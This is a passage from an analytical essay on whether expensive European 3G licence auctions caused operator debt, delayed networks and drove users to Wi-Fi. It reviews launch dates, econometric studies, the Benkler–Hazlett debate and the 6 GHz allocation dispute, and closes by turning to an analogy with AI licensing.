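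Fees could also reduce the number of competitors. *Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Market for Mobile Telecommunications* (Gruber, 2002) models an industry in which each firm pays a fixed cost that includes the licence, and revenue per firm falls as more firms enter. Suppose five operators would each earn €2 billion after running costs but before paying for their licences, while four would each earn €3 billion. If each licence costs €2.5 billion, four operators can make a profit but five cannot. If a government has sold five licences at that price, one operator may fail, or all five may build slowly, share masts or quietly agree to keep prices up.

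Bidders might even count on such an agreement. Gruber considers a market in which a monopolist would earn a profit of Π(1) and two competing firms would earn Π(2) each. Two firms that colluded could split the monopoly profit, so each could afford any licence fee L in the range Π(2) < L < Π(1)/2. If the monopoly profit is 10 and each competing firm would earn 4, a bid of 4.5 would lose money unless the firms colluded. Binmore and Klemperer conceded that fees could encourage collusion, partly because a poorer firm may worry less about fines it could not pay anyway, but they expected competition authorities to cope.

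Bauer also argues that no company can lose money for ever, so prices must eventually cover average costs, including the licence. Castells and Bahia (2019) repeat this argument in *The impact of spectrum prices on consumers*, written on behalf of GSMA, which represents mobile operators. It is the weakest of the objections, because an operator that needs more revenue can't get it by raising a price that is already as high as customers will bear. Average cost matters when a company decides whether to bid, and again when the licence expires. In between, the fee can raise prices only if competitors leave or collude, or if a regulator lets operators charge more to help them recover it. Binmore and Klemperer feared that the British regulator would do this, since it was considering a request to let operators charge more for connecting calls to reflect what they had paid at auction.

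### How much of the debt came from licences

The European Commission's *Towards the Full Roll-Out of Third Generation Mobile Communications* (June 2002) estimated that operators had spent about €110 billion on licences. They had also spent heavily on buying other companies. Their debts rose sharply, and rating agencies downgraded their credit ratings. Investors became less willing to fund them, especially newcomers, just as they needed money to build networks. The Commission concluded that licensing had contributed to the industry's troubles but was "only one among several factors". It had a stake in that conclusion, because it had pressed governments to issue the licences early.

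Nobody can divide a company's debt exactly among its purchases, because money borrowed for one frees cash for another, but the licence prices give a rough idea of how much came from the fees. *It Ain't Heavy... It's My Debt*, an article written during the crisis, puts the debts of France Télécom at $55 billion, Deutsche Telekom at $50 billion and BT at $43 billion, and says these companies had also been on "acquisition sprees".

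Deutsche Telekom paid about €8.4 billion for its German licence, and its subsidiary One2One paid £4 billion for a British one. The two licences together cost roughly €15 billion, or $14 billion at the exchange rates of the time, which was a little under 30% of Deutsche Telekom's debt. The Register's *BT share drop over mounting debt* (2000) quotes the company as calling the German price levels "insane".

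For BT the share was about a third, even counting the whole of the German licence won by Viag Interkom, which BT owned jointly with the energy company E.ON. CNN Money's *BT* (2001) reported that BT's quarterly interest payments had tripled and that the rating agency Standard & Poor's was considering a downgrade, which would raise them further. BT had hoped to reduce its debt by selling shares in a quarter of its mobile business, but had to reconsider when investors showed little interest in shares in Orange. Whalley, who studied how the companies reorganised, describes far-reaching changes at BT, which separated its mobile arm as mmO2 in late 2001 and also sold its directories business, Yell.

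France Télécom's largest purchase was the company Orange, which it bought for €50 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *European carriers search new financial avenues*. It also took 28.5% of the German operator MobilCom. France Télécom's finance chief described the extra borrowing as "bridge financing", to be repaid by selling other assets. Orange's British licence had cost about €7 billion. But licence debt and acquisition debt are hard to separate here, because a buyer of Orange in 2000 was partly paying for its place in the 3G market.

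Licences weighed more heavily on KPN, the Dutch operator. Pinsent Masons' *Business leaders call for reversal of 3G auctions* attributes almost half of KPN's €22 billion debt to the purchase of "a 3G licence". No single licence cost that much, so the figure probably includes about €8.4 billion for licences in Germany, €0.7 billion in the Netherlands and a share of Hutchison's British venture. According to Whalley, KPN's credit rating was close to the level below which large financial institutions would sell its debt, so one more downgrade could have done disproportionate harm.

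MobilCom, a newcomer, is the clearest case of licence fees causing debt. It took out a €4.7 billion bridging loan for its German licence, and IJGlobal's *Crash course* puts its total debt at nearly €7 billion. About two thirds of its debt therefore came from the licence, and it had no large mobile network of its own to earn the money back. The claim that fees loaded operators with debt is true of MobilCom and largely true of KPN, but fees accounted for about a third of the debt at BT and Deutsche Telekom.

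### Returned licences and relaxed terms

Mackley's count of Western European licences suggests that high fees did not break the operators, since the abandoned licences were not concentrated in the countries that charged the most. Governments offered 43 licences by auction and 32 by beauty contest. By 2008, operators had returned or regulators had revoked five of the auctioned licences (12%) and seven of those awarded by beauty contest (22%). Finland and Sweden, which had charged next to nothing, each revoked one. In Norway, where fees were about €32 per inhabitant, one operator went bankrupt in 2001 and another gave up its licence the next year.

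These figures understate the trouble in auction countries, where struggling operators often sold their business or licence to a rival instead. KPN took over Telfort in the Netherlands, and the Austrian operator Mobilkom bought 3G Mobile's licence. Mackley suspects that governments that had held auctions cared more about supporting existing operators, and that those that had held beauty contests set stricter terms and enforced them.

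The count also leaves out damage that crossed borders. Finland had given its own licences away, but its largest operator, the state-owned Sonera, was in difficulty because of a German auction. Group 3G, Sonera's venture with Telefónica of Spain, paid about €8.4 billion for a German licence and stopped operating in July 2002. The loss caused a row in Helsinki, and Kimmo Sasi, the transport and communications minister, called on Germany to refund any company that wanted to hand its licence back.

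Orange's departure from Sweden in December 2002 may be another example. Its Swedish licence had cost almost nothing, but required it to cover 99.98% of the population by the end of 2003. Orange asked for three more years, blaming financial conditions, planning rules and a rival's legal appeal, and the regulator refused. Orange's owner, France Télécom, was heavily in debt, so it made sense to give up a licence that required such expensive coverage.

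Other regulators were more lenient, including several that had charged little for licences. Spain moved its launch deadline from August 2001 to June 2002 and then accepted an experimental service. Portugal extended its deadline twice, to July 2004. Belgium allowed an extra year because operators could not get equipment or planning permission. Norway gave operators 15 more months and cut the share of the population they had to cover from 40% to 30%. According to the Commission, operators in Finland and Sweden met early deadlines by setting up minimal networks for experiments.

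In October 2001, after only two companies had applied for its four licences, France cut the fee for each from €4.95 billion to €619 million plus 1% of revenue. It also lengthened the licences from 15 to 20 years. Gruber takes such renegotiation as a sign that high fees weaken a regulator's control over the companies it has licensed. That seems right for France, but regulators in Belgium and Norway also made concessions, even though their fees were modest.

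### When the networks opened

The price of a licence depended heavily on how many bidders turned up, so comparing launch dates with fees is a fairly good test of whether fees caused delay. The table lists Mackley's launch dates beside the fees, which come from Klemperer for the seven auctions and from Gruber for Norway, Spain, Finland and Sweden. The last column leaves out Hutchison, which was a new entrant in several countries and launched early in most of them.

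| Country | Fee per head | Licences awarded | First 3G launch | First launch by another company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | €650 | April 2000 | March 2003 | April 2004 |
| Germany | €615 | August 2000 | April 2004 | April 2004 |
| Italy | €240 | October 2000 | March 2003 | March 2004 |
| Netherlands | €170 | July 2000 | October 2004 | October 2004 |
| Austria | €100 | November 2000 | April 2003 | April 2003 |
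| Denmark | €95 | September 2001 | October 2003 | October 2005 |
| Norway | €32 | November 2000 | December 2004 | December 2004 |
| Switzerland | €20 | December 2000 | August 2004 | August 2004 |
| Spain | €13 | March 2000 | February 2004 | February 2004 |
| Finland | €0 | March 1999 | September 2004 | September 2004 |
| Sweden | €0 | December 2000 | January 2004 | January 2004 |

Even without Hutchison, the three most expensive countries had 3G by April 2004, while the five cheapest got it in June 2004 on average. Finland was the first to award licences and took five and a half years to launch a commercial service, while Britain took just under three. Spain is counted as cheap, but its government raised the annual charge from $5 million to $135 million per licence in 2001. Without Spain, the cheap countries would look even slower.

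This comparison could still be less clear if groups cut spending in all their markets. Vodafone's launch dates help a little, since its subsidiaries shared a parent and its debts. It launched in Sweden in January 2004, Portugal in February, Italy in March, Britain in April, Spain in May, Greece and the Netherlands in November, and Germany in January 2005. The German licence was expensive and Germany came last, but the British licence cost more and Britain came before Spain and Greece. The local fee does not seem to have determined the order, though the group's total debt could have delayed all the launches.

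Swisscom is a better control because it had no expensive licence in either Switzerland or Germany. It paid only the reserve price in Switzerland, and Debitel, in which it had a stake, won nothing in Germany. Swisscom launched in August 2004, four months after Vodafone in Britain and T-Mobile in Germany. One company can't settle the matter, but its launch date is hard to explain if licence debt was the main cause of the delays.

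Hutchison opened first in Britain and Italy, where licences had been expensive, and later in Austria, Denmark and Sweden. That fits *The Economist*'s prediction about indebted winners. A simpler explanation is that Hutchison had no older network in these countries. An incumbent that postponed 3G kept earning money from its existing customers, while Hutchison earned nothing until it launched.

### Handsets, masts and customers

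Bauer reports that some operators had planned to start much earlier, in spring 2001, but put it off because of hardware and software problems and doubts about the market. European governments had licensed 3G before anyone could sell it. In June 2002 the Commission found that network equipment was available but that consumers could not readily buy a 3G phone. Europeans were used to a signal nearly everywhere, so they needed a handset that could switch to the older network wherever 3G had not arrived. Manufacturers were promising such phones for the second half of the year. Early equipment also dropped calls, ran faulty software and drained its batteries.

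Masts were another obstacle. Residents worried about the masts' radiation and appearance, and local authorities in many countries had their own approval procedures. Luxembourg's rules would have left only about 5% of its land available for masts. These problems affected every operator, regardless of what it had paid for its licence.

The missing handsets can explain the delay until about the end of 2002, but not the rest of it, since Hutchison launched in Britain and Italy in March 2003 and most incumbents waited another year or more. CMS's *3G mobile telephony update on industry position* reported that in Germany Vodafone planned to launch in autumn 2002 and T-Mobile in the third quarter of 2003. Vodafone was more than two years late and T-Mobile at least six months. MobilCom, which had also promised a service in 2002, returned its licence instead. Debt may well have contributed to this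 later part of the delay.

A lack of customers may also have delayed the networks. In Japan, NTT DoCoMo postponed its 3G launch from May to October 2001 and then offered the service only in the Tokyo area. By the end of April 2002 it had about 106,000 paying customers. Meanwhile, Japanese customers were eagerly adopting phones that sent photographs over an improved version of the older network. Japan's experience shows that an operator could run a 3G network two years before most European operators did, but also why it might not hurry to do so.

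European operators could offer something similar. By January 2002 more than 50 of them had upgraded their existing networks with GPRS, a system that carried data faster and kept the phone connected. Europeans wanted to send each other data, and monthly text messages rose from about 4 billion in January 2000 to 30 billion in December 2001, but texts did not need 3G. The European Commission thought financial pressure had led some operators to give GPRS higher priority, which would make debt a cause of delay. But an operator with plenty of cash might have made the same choice, because GPRS was cheaper and already worked.

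The European Commission objected to calling 3G late. European law required governments to let operators start service by the beginning of 2002, but set no date by which operators had to do so. Much of the "delay" appears only when 3G's progress is compared with plans that companies made, and investors welcomed, during the boom.

### What the statistical studies found

In a 2002 paper, Bauer tried to separate the effect of licence fees from other differences between countries, using 18 observations from older mobile networks in Europe and the United States. The model estimated supply and demand together, allowing for competition, wages and population density. An extra $100 in licence fees per customer was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the share of the population that an operator served, which is large relative to the average share of 22.5%.

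The link between higher fees per customer and a smaller share of the population served may also be largely an artefact. An operator that paid $1 billion has a fee of $100 per customer if it has 10 million customers, and $500 if it has only 2 million. Having few customers therefore raises the measured fee and lowers the share of the population served, whether or not the fee did any harm. Sprint PCS in the United States had a fee of $466 per customer, while the sample average was $56.

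The conclusion had changed by the time the work appeared in a journal in 2003. Bauer's *Impact of license fees on the prices of mobile voice service* found "weak hints" that fees influenced prices but no statistically significant evidence of a lasting effect. GSMA's review of earlier research fairly lists this published version as finding no relationship. Anyone who cites Bauer for the view that fees raise prices is probably relying on an earlier draft.

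*3G mobile telecommunications licenses in Europe* (Gruber, 2007) covers 17 Western European countries. 3G services started sooner where governments had granted more licences and later where licences lay unused. Countries that auctioned licences started no sooner than those that used other methods. Gruber also found evidence that bidders had paid more than the planned number of competitors could support. If overbidding left licences unused, fees might have slowed 3G indirectly, although in Mackley's count operators gave up licences more often after beauty contests than after auctions.

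*Does spectrum auctioning harm consumers?* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2011) is the most direct test of whether fees caused delay. The researchers compared 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to estimate how auctions and fees affected prices, launch dates, and the number and size of competitors. They found no evidence of harm, but admit that their sample was small and their method simple. With 21 countries, a delay of a few months could easily go unnoticed.

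The main evidence of harm is Kuroda and Baquero Forero's *The effects of spectrum allocation mechanisms on market outcomes* (2017), which followed 47 countries that had awarded spectrum between 2000 and 2008 and used two statistical methods to estimate the effect of choosing an auction. The share of people using 3G was 1.04–8.95% lower in countries that held auctions. If that is a relative reduction, not a difference in percentage points, a country that would otherwise have had 10 million 3G customers had about 100,000 to 900,000 fewer. GSMA's review gives the range as 2–9% and describes the sample as 47 OECD countries, though the OECD has never had that many members.

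This result concerns auctions, which do not always lead to high fees. Switzerland held an auction and raised €20 per head, while France held a beauty contest and asked for billions. The result also concerns how many people used 3G, not when operators launched it. The effect could come from debt, from the kind of company that wins auctions, or from a difference between countries that the method did not control for. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the sunk-cost argument as proven.

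Cambini and Garelli (2017), in *Spectrum Fees and Market Performance*, studied operators in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014 and found no significant correlation between fees and the industry's revenue. This is some evidence that fees did not raise customers' bills. It is weaker evidence about whether fees held back networks, because an operator can cut its investment for several years before its revenue falls.

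Castells and Bahia assembled a much larger sample for GSMA, with 229 operators in 64 countries from 2010 to 2017. GSMA's own earlier studies had linked expensive spectrum to higher prices, poorer coverage and slower connections, a conclusion its members want regulators to accept. In the 2019 study, Castells and Bahia address the problem that operators bid more where they expect to charge more, so high prices can cause high fees. They therefore also measure the fee as a share of each operator's revenue, and argue that this reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect. But an operator with a poor network will probably earn less, which makes the same fee a larger share of its revenue. Their data also begin in 2010, long after the European launches, so they can't show what delayed those launches.

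### What evidence would settle the matter

A better test would track each operator's annual network spending in each country, alongside its debt and interest payments. Researchers could check whether companies whose credit ratings fell after the auctions cut their building plans more than companies such as Swisscom, which faced the same shortage of handsets. The best comparisons would use fees that differed by chance, for instance because a bidder dropped out the week before the auction.

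The French discount comes closest to an experiment. In October 2001 the government cut the price of a licence by seven eighths, before any 3G network had opened in France. If the fee had been delaying operators, the cut should have led to an earlier launch. SFR, one of the two companies that benefited, opened its network in November 2004, seven months after the first one in Germany. The cut may have come too late to repair the companies' finances, or SFR might have been even slower without it. Comparing SFR's borrowing costs and building plans before and after the cut would show whether it helped.

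Researchers would also have to compare coverage as well as opening dates, because an operator can launch in a few cities and then stop building. Four of the five British operators easily met their 80% coverage target at the end of 2007, while O2, the former mobile arm of BT, reached 75.7%. O2's licence had cost about the same as those of One2One and Orange, so the fee alone cannot explain why it fell short. BT's debts might explain it, if BT's records show that it cut the mobile business's budget for building the network in 2001 to satisfy its lenders.

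## Whether costly licences explain the rise of Wi-Fi

Licence fees were at most one of several causes of 3G's delay in Europe. The delay supports the warning about AI only if it led people to use Wi-Fi for things they would otherwise have done over 3G.

### Fifteen years before the auctions

In 1985 the FCC let anyone use low-power radios in three bands, near 915 MHz, 2.4 GHz and 5.8 GHz. The telecommunications industry overwhelmingly opposed the decision because it feared interference with licensed services. According to The Regulatory Review, one of the few supporters was Lucasfilm, the company behind *Star Wars*, which had struggled to transmit the voice of the robot C-3PO. The new rules soon led to many new garage-door openers and remote controls.

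Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, has argued for unlicensed spectrum since the 1990s. In *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* (2012), he argues that the early rules escaped serious lobbying because no large company yet knew that it could make money from unlicensed radio. Most of the Wi-Fi dates and speeds below, the latter in megabits per second (Mbps), also come from this article.

| Date | Wi-Fi | 3G |
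|---|---|---|
| 1985 | FCC opens three bands | |
| 1997–98 | First 802.11 standard and products, 2 Mbps | Britain starts planning its auction |
| 1999 | 802.11b standard, 11 Mbps (September) | Finland awards Europe's first licences (March) |
| 2000 | 802.11b products go on sale | Six European countries hold auctions |
| 2001 | | First Japanese network opens (October) |
| 2002 | 54 Mbps equipment goes on sale | European shops have few 3G phones |
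| 2003–04 | | Most Western European countries get 3G |
| 2007 | 300 Mbps equipment and the first iPhone, which has Wi-Fi | British coverage deadline |

Engineers finished the 11 Mbps Wi-Fi standard in September 1999, and bidding for British 3G licences did not open until March 2000, so the fees can't explain where Wi-Fi came from. They could still have helped it spread between 2000 and 2004, when European operators were in debt and had little to offer a customer with a laptop.

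Free spectrum doesn't explain much of Wi-Fi's rise by itself either. Anyone could have built a wireless network without a licence in 1986, but a mass market took more than a decade to appear. By then manufacturers had agreed on a standard, many people owned laptops, and more and more homes had a fast internet connection to share between rooms.

After that, Wi-Fi grew very quickly. In October 2002 Werbach wrote that the number of installations had doubled in a year, during a severe technology recession, and that several million laptops had Wi-Fi cards. Smartphones then spread it much further. In a 2013 column for TechCentral, Steve Song, the founder of Village Telco, cited an estimate that manufacturers would ship 2.1 billion Wi-Fi chipsets that year. Song pointed out that operators had not planned this infrastructure, which grew because ordinary people bought routers.

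### Did Wi-Fi spread faster where licences cost more?

If licence fees drove people to Wi-Fi, it should have spread fastest in Britain and Germany, where operators paid more than €600 per inhabitant, and slowest in countries where they paid far less, such as Finland and Switzerland. No published study appears to have compared Wi-Fi sales with licence prices country by country for those years. Such a study would have to account for differences in home broadband, since a wireless router is of little use without a broadband connection.

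The United States offers a rougher test. It held no auction like the European ones in 2000, and its operators could upgrade their networks on frequencies they already held. Werbach was writing mainly about the American market when he described installations doubling in a year, so Wi-Fi could evidently boom without 3G licence fees pushing people towards it. But American operators were not quick to launch 3G either. The comparison is therefore evidence against the fees as a cause, but slow mobile data, whatever the reason for it, may still have helped Wi-Fi.

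Japan had neither problem, because the government awarded its 3G licences without an auction and NTT DoCoMo opened its network in October 2001. Japanese operators came to rely on Wi-Fi anyway. In July 2011 KDDI, the country's second-largest mobile broadband provider, signed a deal to build 100,000 Wi-Fi hotspots. The deal came a decade after the 3G launch and concerned smartphones, so it is weak evidence of why Japanese households bought their first routers. But it shows that an operator with a cheap licence and an early network could still want a lot of Wi-Fi.

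An earlier 3G launch in Europe probably would not have kept many people away from Wi-Fi either. Early 3G networks delivered at most 0.384 Mbps, while an 802.11b router could handle 11 Mbps. Many home broadband lines of the time carried only about half a megabit per second, so the actual difference in internet speed was much smaller. But a household with broadband had already paid for the line and could share it with a laptop in the next room at no extra cost, while mobile operators usually charged for data by the megabyte. Some business travellers would probably have bought a 3G card for their laptop instead of looking for a hotspot, but a family at home seems to have had little reason to do so.

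### Short links and long ones

A transmitter with a range of 2 kilometres covers 400 times the area of one with a range of 100 metres, which is why mobile operators use masts to cover a country and nobody has tried to do so with household routers. A mobile network also hands a moving phone from one mast to the next without dropping the call, while a Wi-Fi router serves people who are staying in one place or barely moving.

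Short range has an advantage when many people want data at once. Suppose a mast and a router can each carry 100 Mbps. If 200 people share the mast, each gets 0.5 Mbps, whereas each member of a family of four sharing the router gets 25 Mbps. The neighbours can use nearly the same frequencies for their own router because walls and distance weaken the signals.

Wi-Fi was still much faster than cellular networks a decade after the 3G launches. Benkler cites tests from 2012 in which American 4G networks averaged between 3 and 14 Mbps, while one of the first routers built to a new Wi-Fi standard reached 208 Mbps at 100 feet. He argues that most heavy use, such as watching video, happens when people are sitting down. He does not conclude that Wi-Fi was better, since 4G worked over much longer distances and in moving cars.

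Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, and complements if they buy more. Wi-Fi and mobile data can be either, depending on the decision. They are substitutes for someone choosing how to watch a film at home, but closer to complements for someone deciding whether to buy a smartphone, because a phone that is fast at home and still works on a train is worth more than one that does only one of these.

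Changes in mobile pricing show that people do substitute between Wi-Fi and mobile data. Digital Trends reported that Americans spent less of their time on Wi-Fi after all four large operators of the day had launched unlimited data plans. Customers on these plans no longer paid for each extra gigabyte, so they had less reason to look for a hotspot. A licence fee would push customers towards Wi-Fi only if it raised the charge for using more data, and the evidence that 3G fees raised prices is weak.

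### How much phone traffic uses Wi-Fi now

Estimates of Wi-Fi's share differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things. DigiconAsia's *Regional smartphone data use is split between Wi‑Fi and 5G* (2026) reports an Opensignal study of twelve Asian and Pacific markets from October to December 2025, in which fixed broadband reached through Wi-Fi carried about 62% of smartphone data. Opensignal's software records normal use on volunteers' phones, but the volunteers may not be typical.

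Wi-Fi's share is rising in some of the countries behind this average and falling in others. Computer Weekly's *5G and Wi-Fi battle for dominance in APAC* reports that mobile networks carry more than half of smartphone data in Taiwan and Malaysia. In Malaysia, cheap unlimited plans and better 5G coverage have drawn traffic away from Wi-Fi. In India and Indonesia, people are moving towards Wi-Fi because home broadband has become cheaper and easier to get.

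In the United States, Opensignal (2026) found that customers who bought mobile service and home broadband from the same company spent on average more than 65% of their time on Wi-Fi between January and March 2026. Wi-Fi's share of their data would be higher, because people save their heaviest use for Wi-Fi. If they used three times as much data per hour on Wi-Fi as on the mobile network, 65% of the time would mean about 85% of the data. Earlier Opensignal figures are close to that estimate. Wi-Fi NOW, a trade publication that promotes the technology, reported in November 2024 that those figures put Wi-Fi's share of American smartphone data at between 82% and 89%, depending on the carrier.

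The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that fixed networks carried 7.3 zettabytes (7.3 trillion gigabytes) in 2025 and mobile networks carried 1.5, or about 17% of all internet traffic (*Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most*, 2025). The fixed figure includes traffic from phones on Wi-Fi, but also from televisions and office computers that may be connected by cable, so it doesn't show Wi-Fi's share of phone traffic. Since 2021, mobile traffic has grown 19% a year and fixed traffic 16%.

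None of these figures measures how much traffic avoids licensed spectrum altogether. Opensignal's Wi-Fi category includes homes that get their broadband by radio from a 4G or 5G mast. A phone in such a home uses an unlicensed band to reach the router, but the router uses a licensed band to reach the mast, so some of the traffic counted as Wi-Fi still depends on a mobile operator's licence. This kind of fixed wireless service is growing in both India and the United States.

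### Why mobile operators wanted the traffic to move

Many operators encouraged their customers to use Wi-Fi, which they would not have done if it had simply been taking their business. When AT&T introduced the iPhone in the United States, customers used more data than its network could carry. The company arranged to buy more licensed spectrum from the chip maker Qualcomm, but the purchase did not close until December 2011. In the meantime AT&T bought Wi-Fi hotspots, and it had almost 30,000 of them by the end of that year. Benkler thinks home and office networks, which iPhones joined whenever they could, relieved AT&T's network even more than the hotspots did.

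AT&T's problem was a lack of capacity, which had nothing to do with the price it had paid for its licences. An operator with spare capacity can carry another video at almost no cost. Once the network is full, the next video requires another mast or more spectrum, and sending it over the customer's own broadband line is much cheaper. Wi-Fi does become more attractive if regulators release little additional spectrum or operators have to pay a lot for it. This is probably the best argument that licensing helped Wi-Fi, but it concerns the cost of expanding a network years after the 3G auctions.

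The case of the French company Free comes closer to the warning. Free failed to get France's fourth mobile licence, so it moved to the unlicensed band and turned its subscribers' home routers into a shared network that any other subscriber nearby could use. But it still wanted a licence, and it got one in 2009. Its rival SFR set up a similar network despite already having a mobile licence, so exclusion from the licensed band can't have been the only motive.

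American cable companies have the clearest financial reason to use Wi-Fi. Charter, whose brand is Spectrum, said in its annual report for 2025 that its mobile service combines customers' home Wi-Fi, 49 million access points outside the home and Verizon's mobile network. In the *CHTR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, managers said nearly 90% of Charter's mobile traffic used the company's own network, including a little carried by small mobile transmitters over a shared band called CBRS.

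Opensignal attributes this partly to the cost of mobile data. If Verizon charged Charter $2 a gigabyte, Charter would owe Verizon $40 a month for a customer who used 20 gigabytes on Verizon's network, but only $4 if 90% of that data went over Charter's own network. A company that paid a fixed annual sum for unlimited use would save nothing by moving traffic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Charter Broadband Losses Less Than Expected*, Charter's chief executive gave another reason, saying that moving traffic to Wi-Fi had helped the company maintain the quality of its mobile service.

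### Benkler's evidence from seven markets

Benkler examined seven American markets in 2012 to see which kind of spectrum companies and their customers chose when they could use either. The markets were mobile broadband, healthcare, electricity networks, inventory tracking, access control, mobile payments and fleet management. Unlicensed or similarly open systems accounted for 80% of wireless healthcare and 70% of the communications in smart electricity grids. They also dominated inventory tracking and access control. Licensed networks led only in fleet management, where vehicles travel long distances, although the delivery company UPS used an open system for its trucks.

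For mobile broadband, Benkler relied on industry measurements that varied widely. Wi-Fi carried 92% of tablet data in December 2011 but only about 40% of data from all mobile devices. The share was 75% on Apple's phones and tablets combined and 29% on Android devices. Benkler suspected that Apple's users were ahead of everyone else, partly because Verizon had been slower than AT&T to move traffic to Wi-Fi. The later American figures suggest that he was right.

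Benkler's comparison of electricity networks is his most useful for testing whether costly 3G licences explain the rise of Wi-Fi. Three quarters of American smart-grid systems used unlicensed mesh networks, in which each meter passes on its neighbours' messages. European smart grids used little wireless, and nearly all of it ran over licensed mobile networks. If expensive licences pushed users into unlicensed bands, Europe should have had more unlicensed systems. Benkler attributes the difference to the available frequencies. The United States had a continuous 26 MHz band just above 900 MHz with fairly generous power limits, while Europe had only fragments below 1 GHz with strict limits. Other differences between the two electricity industries may also have mattered, but the cost of 3G licences does not seem to have.

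### Hazlett's objections and the bands that failed

Thomas Hazlett, an economist who once worked at the FCC, is among the best-known defenders of exclusive licences. Benkler quotes an article by Hazlett and Evan Leo that judges licensed and unlicensed spectrum by what people pay for. They counted more than 130 million subscribers to high-speed data over exclusively owned frequencies, and at most a few hundred thousand subscribers to internet providers that used unlicensed bands. In 2006 the world spent about $225 billion on equipment for licensed wide-area networks, including handsets, and $3.8 billion on equipment for unlicensed local ones.

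Benkler replies that the subscriber count leaves out everyone who uses Wi-Fi to connect to a cable or telephone line, as nearly all Wi-Fi users do. He also objects to comparing sales, because a cheap technology will always look small by that measure, even when it replaces an expensive one. In 2006 American newspapers earned about 190 times as much from classified advertisements as the website Craigslist earned in total, but by 2009 the newspapers had lost more than four fifths of that income.

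Benkler's preference for counting traffic has a similar flaw. A 5-gigabyte film uses about ten thousand times as much data as a one-minute phone call, but a driver who has just crashed would give up the film to make the call. Benkler concedes that data sent on the move may be worth more per bit, though he doubts that this justifies what operators charge in a market with so little competition. Counting traffic exaggerates the importance of Wi-Fi, just as counting sales exaggerates that of licensed networks. A better measure would be how much customers would pay to keep each one if they had to give up the other.

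Hazlett also predicted trouble from overcrowding. In 2000 he described the 2.4 GHz band as heading for a contentious mess, because supporters of Wi-Fi and of a rival standard, HomeRF, wanted incompatible rules. Wi-Fi won and the band kept working, which Benkler takes as a reason to distrust later versions of the same prediction. He argues that crowding gives manufacturers a reason to build better equipment, and notes that Wi-Fi's top speed rose from 2 Mbps in 1998 to 1,300 Mbps in 2012. But Hazlett and Leo had a point when they wrote that successful products fill the bands they use. Wi-Fi companies now ask regulators for more spectrum for this reason.

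Defenders of exclusive licences also point to two unlicensed or lightly licensed bands that disappointed. In the 1990s the FCC set aside frequencies for unlicensed personal communications services, meant for devices such as office phones, and Benkler accepts that this band failed outright. A later band between 3.65 and 3.7 GHz, meant largely for small internet providers, did only slightly better. Benkler blames the rules for both bands, which were more elaborate than those for the bands Wi-Fi used. The defenders argue that the regulator guessed wrong about what people wanted, and that the owner of a licence would have had a financial reason to correct the mistake.

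Benkler answers that owners were slow to correct such mistakes in practice. AT&T needed spectrum urgently, and other companies had plenty of unused spectrum, but trading it took years. For the 3G comparison, the failed bands show that removing the licence does not guarantee that anyone will use a band. People used 2.4 GHz because they could buy useful devices that worked in it.

### The fight over 6 GHz

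Wi-Fi and mobile companies are now competing for the band between 5,925 and 7,125 MHz, which carries signals well enough for both. In 2020 the FCC opened all 1,200 MHz to unlicensed devices. Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have also opened the whole band, according to the Dynamic Spectrum Alliance's *Europe’s Approach to the Upper 6 GHz Band* (2026). GSMA's *Where are we now with 6 GHz?* reports that India, Brazil and Mexico favour mobile networks in the upper part.

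In Europe the dispute is over the top 700 MHz. In November 2025 the Radio Spectrum Policy Group, which advises the European Commission, recommended giving mobile operators priority in 540 MHz of it. The other 160 MHz stays frozen until a world radio conference in 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Europe sets out its spectrum roadmap for 6G*. Germany had wanted mobile to have priority in all 700 MHz. heise online's *EU Frequency Group* reports that German associations of broadband, energy and municipal companies instead wanted 320 MHz for Wi-Fi and asked for that.

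Britain decided not to wait, and in July 2026 Ofcom's *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band for commercial mobile and Wi-Fi* (2026) gave Wi-Fi priority in the disputed 160 MHz and mobile priority in the remaining 540 MHz. Wi-Fi may also use the mobile part, but only under the control of an automated database like the American one, so that the regulator can move devices off those frequencies when mobile networks arrive.

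The mobile industry had argued that each operator would need 200 MHz for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, or 600 MHz in total for the three British operators with their own networks. Ofcom replied that the industry had made a similar case for 5G, asking for 100 MHz per operator, and that operators in several large countries had launched 5G successfully with less. It also thought another 125 MHz just above the band might become available.

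Ofcom favoured Wi-Fi in the 160 MHz because those frequencies would help Wi-Fi more than mobile. In a block of flats, up to eight nearby routers may need separate channels. Wi-Fi already had 500 MHz in the lower part of the band, which is enough for eight channels of 40 MHz but not for eight of 80 MHz, the next standard width. With 660 MHz, all eight routers can have 80 MHz, which roughly doubles what each can carry. The same 160 MHz would have added just under 10% to the mobile operators' total low- and mid-frequency spectrum once they had the 540 MHz.

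Mobile companies also said that Wi-Fi had no urgent need for the band, since few people used the 6 GHz frequencies it already had. That use now seems to be growing. ABI Research's *Two Competing Visions for the Upper 6 GHz Band Take Shape* found that shipments of 6 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to Europe rose by 46% in 2025, and projected a further 76% rise in 2026. Mobile equipment for the band was still scarce.

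In the United States the argument is partly about money. A budget law of July 2025 requires the government to auction at least 800 MHz of spectrum and aims to raise around $85 billion. Bubley's *After Budget Bill, Do No Harm to CBRS and 6 GHz* points out that the law protects two bands that the military uses but not 6 GHz. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC when it opened 6 GHz to unlicensed use in 2020, now runs the mobile industry's trade association. He praised the law, according to Fierce Network's *CTIA praises, Wi-Fi decries 'One Big Beautiful Bill'*. The administration says the band will stay unlicensed, and in January 2026 the FCC (2026) approved a new class of higher-power devices for it.

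High auction prices could therefore hold Wi-Fi back, because a government that opens a band to everyone gives up the money it could have raised by selling it. Benkler argues that the attraction of this revenue already distorts spectrum policy. In 2011 staff of the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would have barred the FCC from opening any new band to unlicensed devices unless their manufacturers outbid the mobile operators for it at auction. If 100 manufacturers would each gain $20 million from an open band, and a mobile operator would pay $1 billion for exclusive use, the open band is worth twice as much, at $2 billion. But the operator wins the auction, because each manufacturer can use an open band whether or not it contributes to the bid, and so has a reason to let the others pay. Benkler writes that there would have been no Wi-Fi if the draft had been law in 1985.

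## How an AI licence differs from a spectrum licence and what a fee would change

The history of 3G offers little evidence that licence fees drove people to Wi-Fi. An AI licence could still push people towards less governed channels, because it differs from a spectrum licence in at least six ways, some of which make leaving easier.

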